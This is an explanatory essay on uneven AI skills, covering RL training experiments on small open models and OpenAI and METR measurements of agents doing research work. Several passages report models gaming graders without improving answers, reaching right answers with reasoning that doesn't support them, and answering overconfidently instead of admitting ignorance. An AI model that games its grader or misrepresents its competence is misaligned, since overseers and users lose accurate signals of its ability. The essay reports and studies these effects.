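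The networks were uneven even though the game meets the conditions in Karpathy's and Lee's rival explanations. A computer can check every answer, the training and test boards follow the same rules, and the supply of boards is endless. Rarity may explain some of the errors, but giving the networks more boards near the boundaries didn't reliably fix them. Exact totals didn't guarantee success either. Only one of the three networks that received them in the last study met all of Tsiokos's criteria.

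This shows that skills can be uneven even when training uses a perfect simulation and checkable results, but not that large models misread clocks for the same reasons. The networks had about 40,000 parameters, and GPT-3 had roughly four million times as many. Each version had only three runs, and their results often differed widely. Tsiokos also developed the theory that inspired the game, although he set his criteria before running each study. He leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way, and suggests checking whether their later training preserves intermediate skills.

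### Will the weak skills catch up?

Some people expect unevenness to stop mattering even if its causes remain. The writer Tomas Pueyo drew human ability as a circle of fixed size and AI ability as an irregular blob that grows until it covers the circle. AI would still be much better at some things than others, but even its worst skills would be better than ours. Mollick gives the example of running a vending machine, where AI's relative weakness would hardly matter if it were still better than any person. For now, AI is still bad at this kind of work. When Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, Toner recounts, Claude did not immediately accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

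According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the data scientist Colin Fraser replied with a different drawing. He drew AI as a star whose points grow longer while the gaps between them stay deep, so the star never covers the circle.

To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose that people score 100 on each of two skills, on a scale with no upper limit.

| | AI's stronger skill | AI's weaker skill | Gap |
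|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Pueyo's future | 900 | 120 | 780 |
| Fraser's future | 900 | 60 | 840 |

Unevenness more than triples in both scenarios, so measuring it can't settle the argument. The important question is whether and when the weaker skill passes 100.

The record so far is mixed. The Algorithmic Bridge cited the ARC-AGI-3 games as an example of a deep gap, but the best score on them has since risen steeply, which looks like Pueyo's blob. GPT-4 and GPT-5, however, both scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, which looks like Fraser's star. Coey (2026) notes in *On Jaggedness* that whether people judge AI by its best or worst performance seems closely related to their overall view of what AI can do.

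Benchmarks probably make the catching-up look broader than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. Karpathy would also expect the fastest progress on these clear-cut tasks. According to Thinking Aides' *Rising Tides*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech warns that near-perfect performance on most text-based tasks may still be years away, although some have read the study as showing a "general rising tide" of automation.

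How uneven AI skills remain depends partly on whether progress in a few subjects spreads to the rest. Hanson observes that a country might do well to pick people for its most important jobs by their mathematical ability, but it wouldn't get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling the world mathematical advice. If intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning, a model that is extremely good at mathematics should soon pick up other work, but if it is mostly a large library of particular skills, developers will have to train them one by one. Hanson bets that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, rather than a few general tricks. If so, training a model on mathematics may not help it much with other work.

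Toner accepts that AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things, and argues only that it may stay uneven for long enough to matter. She compares this to hot and cold fluid in a box. The temperature will even out in the end, but swirls of hot and cold last a long time, and anyone caught in one will care more about the swirl than about the final temperature.

Besides checkability and context, she gives two reasons why the unevenness may last. The first is that some work has opponents. A scientist who uses AI wants it to succeed, while a military system has to cope with enemies trying to make it fail. This reason concerns where AI is useful more than what it can do, since the same model can be good enough for a laboratory and far too easy to trick for an army. The second is that some work is physical, even when it looks intellectual. Her husband, a chemist, builds a part, finds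 out why it doesn't quite work and builds another. She doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could advise him as well as an experienced colleague can.

Toner herself mentions the best argument against her view, which is that once AI can do AI research, it could work on removing any of its own weaknesses. She thinks that people who expect this might be right. But researchers of any kind need to find out whether a fix has worked, and for some skills that is slow. Her example of a task without a good reward signal is business strategy, where results take years to appear. Automated research would probably close the easily measured gaps first, which could leave AI more uneven for a while.

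Mollick argues that even a small weakness can stop AI from taking over a whole job. In one study, GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are painstaking summaries of medical research. People would have needed about 12 years of working time. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick concludes that an expert still has to handle those cases.

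Gaps in AI's skills may not protect many human jobs. If AI does 95% of a job almost instantly, the job still needs a person for the remaining 5%, but that person can do the work of 20. Unless demand for that work grows enormously, employers will need far fewer people.

Mollick also expects bottlenecks to disappear suddenly. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system, and Mollick argues that laboratories concentrate on such problems once they notice them. For instance, poor image generation held back AI-made presentations until Google released a much better image model. Other bottlenecks are unrelated to AI's skills. Under either Pueyo's or Fraser's view of the future, a clinical trial would still have to recruit patients and follow them over time. By mid-2026, Mollick thought that progress was accelerating and that the frontier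 was still jagged (*The twilight of the chatbots*, One Useful Thing).

The disagreement affects what people should do now. If AI will soon be good at everything, those who want to use it for safety research or defence against biological attacks could reasonably wait for better models. Toner argues that if progress stays uneven, they should push these uses as hard as they can today, because otherwise AI may remain bad at defence.

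## Training experiments on whether reinforcement learning widens the gaps

If Karpathy's checkability account is right, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards should make models more uneven, because it trains them only on tasks a computer can check. Since 2025, researchers have tested this in many experiments, mostly on small open models, by training a model on one kind of task and measuring its other skills before and after. Training on one subject usually did not harm the other skills and often improved them, but the gains were very unequal.

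### Wider gaps without any losses

A model trained on logic might get better only at logic, get better at other tasks too, or get worse at them. People may or may not call any of these outcomes "more jagged", depending on whether they are looking for losses in ability or for differences in ability between tasks.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with about four billion parameters. "Base" means that it has been pre-trained but not trained as an assistant. They trained one copy on 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

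| Test | Before logic training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 21.1% | 97.7% | +76.6 |
| Mathematics | 36.4% | 60.6% | +24.2 |
| Science | 8.1% | 21.5% | +13.4 |
| Other puzzles | 2.8% | 6.2% | +3.4 |
| Gap between best and worst | 33.6 | 91.5 | +57.9 |

Every score rose, but the gap between the best and the worst almost tripled. Training another copy of the model on "other puzzles", its weakest skill, narrowed the gap from 37.9 points to 29.4. The same method can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether it trains a strong skill or a weak one. Training on mathematics or science widened the gap by about 20 percentage points, but the gap hardly changed when measured in log-odds.

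These are raw scores. Yang and colleagues didn't give people the same tests, so the experiment shows how the skills diverged but not how uneven they were by human standards.

### Learning to put the answer in a box

The ideal experiment would start with one model and train a separate copy in each subject. Researchers would test the original and every copy on all the subjects, using the same prompts. They would repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance, and test people too. They would also train one copy by rewarding it only for putting its answers in the required format.

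Yang and colleagues came close by testing all four subjects after training in each, but they had no copy of the model rewarded only for the form of its answers. A base model often ignores instructions about where to put its final answer, and a marking program counts the response as wrong if it can't find one. Their science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The model scored 8% to 11% before training, which suggests it often gave no answer the program could read.

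*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, with no extra training, scored 71.6% on the same 500 mathematics problems where Yang and colleagues had recorded 36% to 42%. The copy that practised logic finished at 60.6%, still below Yin's score. Logic practice may therefore have added little mathematical ability, and mostly helped the model use the ability it already had.

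Formatting can't explain every gain. Yin and colleagues separated reasoning errors from badly presented answers on their mathematics test. Before training, the model reasoned well but presented its answer badly on only 1.8% of problems. Training on mathematics reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% of problems to 19.6%. This seven-point gain is smaller than the 18 to 26 points that Yang and colleagues found, so anyone comparing the studies should check the starting scores first.

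### Practising mathematics or copying it

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of the larger Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned by imitation, with training that made it more likely to reproduce, word for word, correct solutions written by a bigger model. The researchers then gave both copies 12 tests, and the table shows eight of them.

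| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
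| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores, although instruction-following gained less than a point. Imitation lowered seven of them. The standard deviation across the 12 tests fell from 22 points to 19 after reinforcement learning and rose to 25 after imitation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made the model's scores slightly more even, partly because competition mathematics had been one of its weakest skills.

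Huan and colleagues summarise the spread of the gains with a "transferability index". They calculate the average relative gain on a group of tests and divide it by the average relative gain on mathematics:

index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere ÷ average relative gain in mathematics)

For the four tests that need little reasoning, the index is 29 after reinforcement learning, which means those skills gained about 29% as much as mathematics did. But nearly 90% of that gain comes from the test of answering questions in conversation, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a 182% gain. Without that test, the index drops to about 5. Reinforcement learning didn't harm these skills, but it didn't improve them much.

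Yin and colleagues also found losses from imitation. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions, its score fell from 71.6% to 65.8% on mathematics and from 43.4% to 10.1% on graduate-level science. When they trained it on mathematics with reinforcement learning instead, its mathematics score rose to 79.8% and its science score stayed at 43.4%.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

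One explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of copies with different settings to compare the two methods at the same level of skill on the new task. After reinforcement learning, the language models' scores on six older tests, including general knowledge and programming, hardly changed. Models trained by imitation to similar skill on the new task lost much more of their earlier abilities.

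To measure how far a model has moved, the researchers compared its probabilities for each output y before training, p₀(y), and after, p(y). The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p₀(y) ln[p₀(y) ÷ p(y)],

averaged over prompts from the new task. It is zero if nothing has changed.

They also built a toy version in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the picture shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network sees a 4.

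| | "4" | "2" | "7" | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After a reward for any even digit | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After imitating the label "2" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both trained networks are right 99% of the time. The reward only has to shift probability away from "7", because "4" was already acceptable. Imitation also makes the network abandon "4" needlessly, which may change parameters that other skills depend on.

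In the toy version, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes, an older task. For the language models it explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues then chose labels for imitation that kept the network as close as possible to where it started, and it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. So the small change seems to protect old skills, rather than anything special about rewards.

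The result is reassuring about the loss of old skills, but it doesn't rule out wider gaps, because a model can stay close to its starting point and keep every old skill while improving enormously at one task.

### Skills that need their own practice

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained some models on 3,000 examples from a single subject and others on all 18,000 examples together.

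The model improved at mathematics, programming and science whichever subject it practised, but it improved at logic, simulation and table tasks mainly when it practised each one specifically. Practice in other subjects raised its scores on easy mathematics and programming tests far more than on hard ones.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already covered mathematics, programming and science thoroughly, so practice in any subject would bring out those skills, while the model had to learn the others almost from scratch. Yang and colleagues later found the same division, as logic and puzzles improved little with practice in other subjects. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check what was in Qwen's pre-training data.

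Two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B illustrate the effect of narrow practice. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on competition mathematics and 0.5% on zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to fill in a grid of who lives where and owns what. Guru-32B, which Cheng and colleagues trained on all six subjects, scored 34.9% on the mathematics and 45.2% on the puzzles. The two teams used different methods and amounts of training, so the subjects may not account for the whole difference.

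Training on harder problems can reduce how much a model's skill carries over to other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model mostly on difficult mathematics, it scored 5.9 points higher on competition mathematics than a copy trained on a full range of problems, but 9.2 points lower on a fairly easy programming test (73.1% against 82.3%). Both copies had been trained, so these figures don't show whether the first fell below its starting point, but its programming accuracy did collapse partway through the run.

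### When one subject follows another

Companies train models on many subjects, so it matters how training on one affects the others. Cheng and colleagues found that training on all six subjects together worked about as well for each subject as training on it alone. Yang and colleagues found much the same for three subjects, but got very different results when they trained the model on one subject after another.

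| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |

In the last row, the science score fell almost to chance level. The model was trained on logic last, so it had no time to forget it, yet its logic score ended 24 points below that of a copy trained only on logic. The earlier training seems to have made logic harder to learn.

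*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports two problems when models are trained on conversation and mathematics one after the other. Training on the second subject typically lowered performance on the first, which the paper calls "forgetting". Sometimes the earlier training also limited progress on the second subject, which it calls "rigidity".

These losses seem hard to reconcile with the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. The results may differ because Shenfeld and colleagues tested broad skills from pre-training, while Yang and colleagues tested skills that the model had only just acquired, which may be more fragile. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring both kinds of skill in the same model, though the experiment would take fairly few resources.

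### Fewer refusals and smaller headlines

Reinforcement learning can also do damage that an accuracy score doesn't show. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, revised in May 2026, argue that this training makes models answer when they should say they don't know. They compared ordinary assistants with reasoning versions on factual questions. Accuracy in the table covers only questions that every version of a model attempted. Calibration error is the average mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

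| | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, assistant | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, assistant | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3, assistant | 480 | 27.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, after reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.32 |

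The Qwen models almost stopped declining to answer, even though their knowledge had not increased. Users who relied on "I don't know" to spot a model's weaknesses would lose that clue. DeepSeek-R1 also declined less often, but it became more accurate and better calibrated, so this harm isn't inevitable.

Reinforcement learning may not have caused the Qwen results either. Versions that had learned to reason by imitation declined to answer about as few questions (102 and 76). Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the drawbacks aren't unique to verifiable rewards. They also cite studies in which reasoning models followed instructions less well, but Huan's model got no worse at following them.

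They also complain that developers often allow the trained model more attempts than the untrained one, or report a lucky run. Tu and colleagues retested seven published models with the same number of attempts, the same marking program and similar prompts. Open-RS3-1.5B's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems, fell from the published 46.7% to 30.9%. STILL-3-1.5B's fell from 39.3% to 31.5%.

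If a developer calculated Open-RS3's gain by comparing its published score with a fixed starting score, retesting would shrink that gain by nearly 16 points. This is the most extreme of the 14 cases Tu and colleagues list. Eight scores were lower on retesting and six were higher, and the published scores were only about two points too high on average. The list leaves out the models' scores before training, so it is stronger evidence that published results are unreliable than that gains disappear.

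Some test problems were probably in the pre-training data as well. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B-Base only the first 80% of each MATH500 problem, it still reached the right answer 58% of the time. It never did so on the newer AIME 2025. The newer problems are also harder, which explains some of the difference, but 58% is suspiciously high for incomplete questions. Huan and colleagues used the same model and MATH500, but their finding that mathematics improved doesn't depend on that test, because the model's score on AIME 2025 also rose, from 9.3% to 38.0%.

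### New skills or better odds

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything, or only makes it produce its best existing answers more often. They try to settle this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in K attempts is

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

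A model that already has a skill, but rarely uses it, will score low on one attempt and high on a thousand.

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues found the trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues proposed that the original models already contained all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training made these easier to find but caused some to be lost.

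An invented test of 100 problems shows how that could happen. Before training, the model solves 50 easy problems 60% of the time and 50 hard ones 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 95% on the easy problems and 10% on 30 of the hard ones, but lowers it to zero on the other 20.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 51 |
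| 16 | 64 | 74 |
| 64 | 86 | 80 |
| 256 | 99.7 | 80 |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve 20 problems that the untrained model would solve given enough attempts.

Wen and colleagues object that many of the untrained model's late successes are guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning correct.

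They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. When only the final answer counted, the untrained model caught up with enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. In competitive programming, where guessing rarely works, a trained seven-billion-parameter model also stayed ahead on most versions of the test.

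The weak point in this evidence is the language model that checked the reasoning. If the checker follows the trained model's style better, it may wrongly reject good solutions from the untrained one. But Wen and colleagues inspected doubtful cases by hand and agreed with the rejections, and the programming result doesn't depend on a checker. So the claim that this training never adds anything looks wrong.

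Yue and colleagues may still be right about many tasks. On easier mathematics tests, the untrained model in Wen's study caught up with the trained one even when its reasoning had to be correct. On a test with many physics problems, the trained model had no advantage. Cheng and colleagues found that their smaller model lost its lead on AIME at 64 attempts, while their larger one kept it. Both models gained new ability on zebra puzzles. Training seems most likely to add a skill when the starting model had little of it. Practice in other subjects also helped least with such skills.

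Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, explain how training could remove a correct method. The model tries each problem only a few times, so it may never use one of its rarer methods in that batch. Their formula for where such a batch pushes the probability of method i is

new probability = old probability × exp(NᵢAᵢ ÷ βG) ÷ Z.

Here Nᵢ is the number of the G attempts that used method i, Aᵢ is positive for correct methods and negative for wrong ones, β sets how strongly training limits changes to the model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If no attempt used a method, its Nᵢ is zero, so only dividing by Z changes its probability.

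Suppose a model uses correct method A 60% of the time, correct method B 10% and a wrong method 30%. In four attempts, it uses A three times and the wrong method once. With β at 1, the formula raises A to 76% and lowers B to 8% and the wrong method to 16%. The model is now right 84% of the time instead of 70%, but B has become rarer even though it works. After enough such batches, B could vanish. If only B solves a related problem, the model will get worse at it.

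Fan and colleagues showed such damage spreading in a small image-recognition experiment, in which training a model only on Persian cats made it worse at recognising Siamese ones. Their remedy, which gives more weight to difficult problems and encourages rarer methods, improved results on six mathematics tests by 2% to 3%. Some of the losses from narrow training may therefore come from details that developers can fix.

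### Rewards without an exact check

If verifiable rewards favour checkable work, the obvious response is to reward other work too. The oldest way to do this is with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers. Yin and colleagues separated the effect of this reward from the effect of the subject by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, some on mathematics and others on open-ended conversation. The last column shows how often a language model judge preferred each copy's answer to one from an early version of GPT-4.

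| Practice and reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| Half of each, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 76.6 |

The copy of the model trained only on conversation improved at mathematics almost as much as the copy trained only on mathematics, although its training included no correct answers to learn from. The reward model may give higher scores to good reasoning, and some of the conversation prompts may have required reasoning.

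Gains also carried over from mathematics to conversation, but less far. Training on mathematics with an exact check raised the conversation score by 38 points, more than it raised the mathematics score. The conversation score was still 15 points lower than with direct training on conversation. General-Reasoner-4B did no better at conversation, scoring 65.0. Other researchers had trained it on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, also with exact answers to check against.

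The conversation scores call for some caution because a language model assigned them, and it may give higher scores for the same features that the reward model rewards. Length may be one of these features, since the trained models wrote longer answers. The conversation-trained copy still led by 77.0 to 62.8 after the researchers corrected for length and formatting. Pleasant, helpful conversation is also very different from a judgement task such as writing a business strategy.

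For harder work, developers can give a grading model a rubric, a list of separate things a good answer should do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this approach, cites one study in which combining exact checks with rubrics worked better than either alone. Rubrics can help even where exact checks exist. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), a grader with a list of typical errors trained better models than a grader without one in both mathematics and programming, and in mathematics it also did better than the exact check.

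A model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to score well with its grader without giving better answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run with 402 prompts and about seven grading criteria for each. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the prompts, then declined. On a separate test of following instructions, scores for eight of nine instruction types held steady or improved, so the training did little visible harm elsewhere. But when the researchers had a different model grade new answers, the result was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the answers improved or only became better suited to the first grader.

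Graders that reason before giving a score may be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained with such graders got very high scores from a stronger judge that took no part in the grading, while models trained with ordinary graders did not. But the stronger judge is also a language model and may miss the same flaws as the graders. Settling whether the answers improved would require experts to judge them without knowing how each one was produced.

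Exact checks can also be scarce or wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with as few as eight problems, with deliberately wrong answer keys, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs instead of a known answer. Training on eight mathematics problems raised a small Qwen model's scores by 29.7 points on MATH500 and 10.5 points on a science test. That model was already specialised in mathematics. A Llama model gained 10.8 and 3.9 points on the same tests.

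The Llama models quickly learned to answer the training problems correctly, often with reasoning that didn't support the answer, but they improved little on new problems. Qwen models did the same on graph problems, which are probably rare in their pre-training data. Rahman and colleagues then gave a Llama model extra pre-training on mathematics and had it imitate worked-out reasoning before reinforcement learning, after which it could learn from all three kinds of weak reward. So what a model learned earlier strongly affects how far its gains spread. This supports Cheng's explanation with experimental evidence rather than a guess about Qwen's data.

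### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters because, as Wen and colleagues note, this kind of training is expensive. Results can change with model size, as they did for Cheng's two models on AIME. The experiments also relied heavily on Qwen models, and the Llama results show that another model family can behave quite differently.

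Many of the studies also began with base models, whose scores can jump as soon as they learn to present an answer. A company would normally have taught its model this already, so it should expect smaller gains in unrelated subjects than some of these experiments found.

Frontier developers don't publish which tasks they train on or in what proportions, and the experiments suggest that these choices matter a lot. Training mostly on skills a model is already good at would probably widen the gaps, while concentrating on its weak skills could narrow them. A company could do either and still truthfully say that it had used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and that no test score had fallen.

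The small experiments are better evidence about what is possible. They show that mathematics practice needn't damage other skills, that some skills barely improve without direct practice, and that the order of training can matter. None of them tested the kinds of failures that led people to call frontier models jagged, such as misreading a clock or telling someone to walk to the car wash. A developer could test those directly by measuring the same skill profile in one model just before and just after its reinforcement learning, and in a group of people. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the largest before-and-after pair in these studies, but Tu and colleagues compared them only on factual questions.

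## Uneven performance in AI laboratories' own work

AI companies use their best models to help build the next ones, and OpenAI has begun to publish how often the models succeed at this work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, covers OpenAI's coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs and can carry out multi-step jobs. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On jobs of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Unlike the training experiments, these figures cover frontier models doing real jobs, but nobody controlled which jobs the models received.

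The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Jobs agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Monitoring a training run means watching its progress and noticing problems. Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. The Russian technology site iXBT reports the rates for technical questions and environments in its article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

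These success rates don't closely match how easily the work can be checked. Agents did worst on code for serving a model, though tests can check much of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* shows the same pattern across broader categories. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication jobs and 58% of analysis jobs, but only 43% of jobs building research infrastructure, even though infrastructure is easier to check than communication.

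The kinds of work may differ in difficulty, though. Telling a colleague that a run has crashed is easier than rewriting the software that serves a model to millions of people. The standard for success may also be stricter for code, which has to run, than for a message, which only has to look right. The graders in the consulting experiment gave high marks to well-written memos that recommended the wrong brand, and an automatic judge could make the same mistake.

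### How OpenAI sampled, timed and judged the jobs

OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The jobs were real requests that its researchers had made to coding agents. OpenAI counted people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers, and the records cover most of the researchers' use of agents. OpenAI sorted the jobs by an estimate of how long a person would need, and used an AI system, an "agentic classifier", to decide whether each had succeeded. The charts leave out jobs whose outcome was uncertain, and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report used an updated version of this method, so the two sets of rates may not be comparable.

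Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier labels 30% of jobs uncertain and 46% of the rest successful. The true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain jobs failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. The uncertain share probably also differs between kinds of work, because it is usually easier to tell whether a training run has started than whether an analysis drew the right conclusion.

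The November rates count only jobs that agents finished without human intervention. That is a demanding standard, because an agent that needs one sentence of advice to finish a job still saves a researcher hours. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs.

A bigger gap in the record is work that researchers hardly delegate. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. If nobody asks an agent to choose a research direction, success rates on delegated jobs can't show how well it would do so. OpenAI's interviews provide a little evidence. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), some researchers said that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review.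 Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

### When researchers choose the jobs

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. As people learn what an agent is good at, they adjust which tasks they give it, and this can create or hide a gap in its performance between two kinds of work.

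In the first case, an agent is equally good at monitoring and at serving code. It succeeds at 80% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones in both. But 95% of the monitoring jobs it gets are easy, compared with 10% of the serving jobs.

In the second case, the agent really is better at monitoring. It succeeds at 90% of easy monitoring jobs and 50% of hard ones, compared with 60% and 10% for serving code. Researchers give it all their monitoring jobs, half of which are hard, but only the easy serving jobs.

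| | Monitoring, measured | Serving code, measured | Measured gap | Gap if half of each kind were hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 77% | 26% | 51 points | 0 |
| Unequal skill | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 35 points |

The first row comes close to OpenAI's real figures for these two kinds of work, even though the agent in that row isn't weaker at either. The 54-point gap between 79% and 25% therefore depends on both OpenAI's agents and its staff, though this doesn't make the first row the likely explanation.

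The same problem affects the trend. If an agent always succeeded at 80% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones, its overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% if the easy share of its jobs rose from 5% to 43%. A shift that large seems unlikely within a group of jobs that all take a person two to four hours, so the agents probably did get better. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were handing over longer and higher-level jobs than before, and if the jobs within each length group also became harder, the rates understate the improvement.

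OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by giving the agents a random sample of all its researchers' tasks, including the ones the researchers kept for themselves.

### METR's harder tests

METR, the non-profit that ran the trials with programmers, chooses the tasks itself, so delegation can't distort its results. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

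p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ H)ᵏ],

where H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which on this curve is H ÷ 4^(1/k). If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if k is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

This measure needs some tasks that the best agents fail, and METR was running out of them. In January, its suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which took a person eight hours or longer, according to METR's post on that version (2026). Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks.

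The tasks also left out most of what makes work messy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. A program could score every task, which limited how open-ended the tasks could be and how much they called for value judgements. No task involved dealing with other agents, and few made it important to use a limited resource efficiently.

METR tried to address both problems on 20 November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. (AI R&D is research and development on AI itself.) The fullest press account is Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original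 suite, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It also added judgement tasks.

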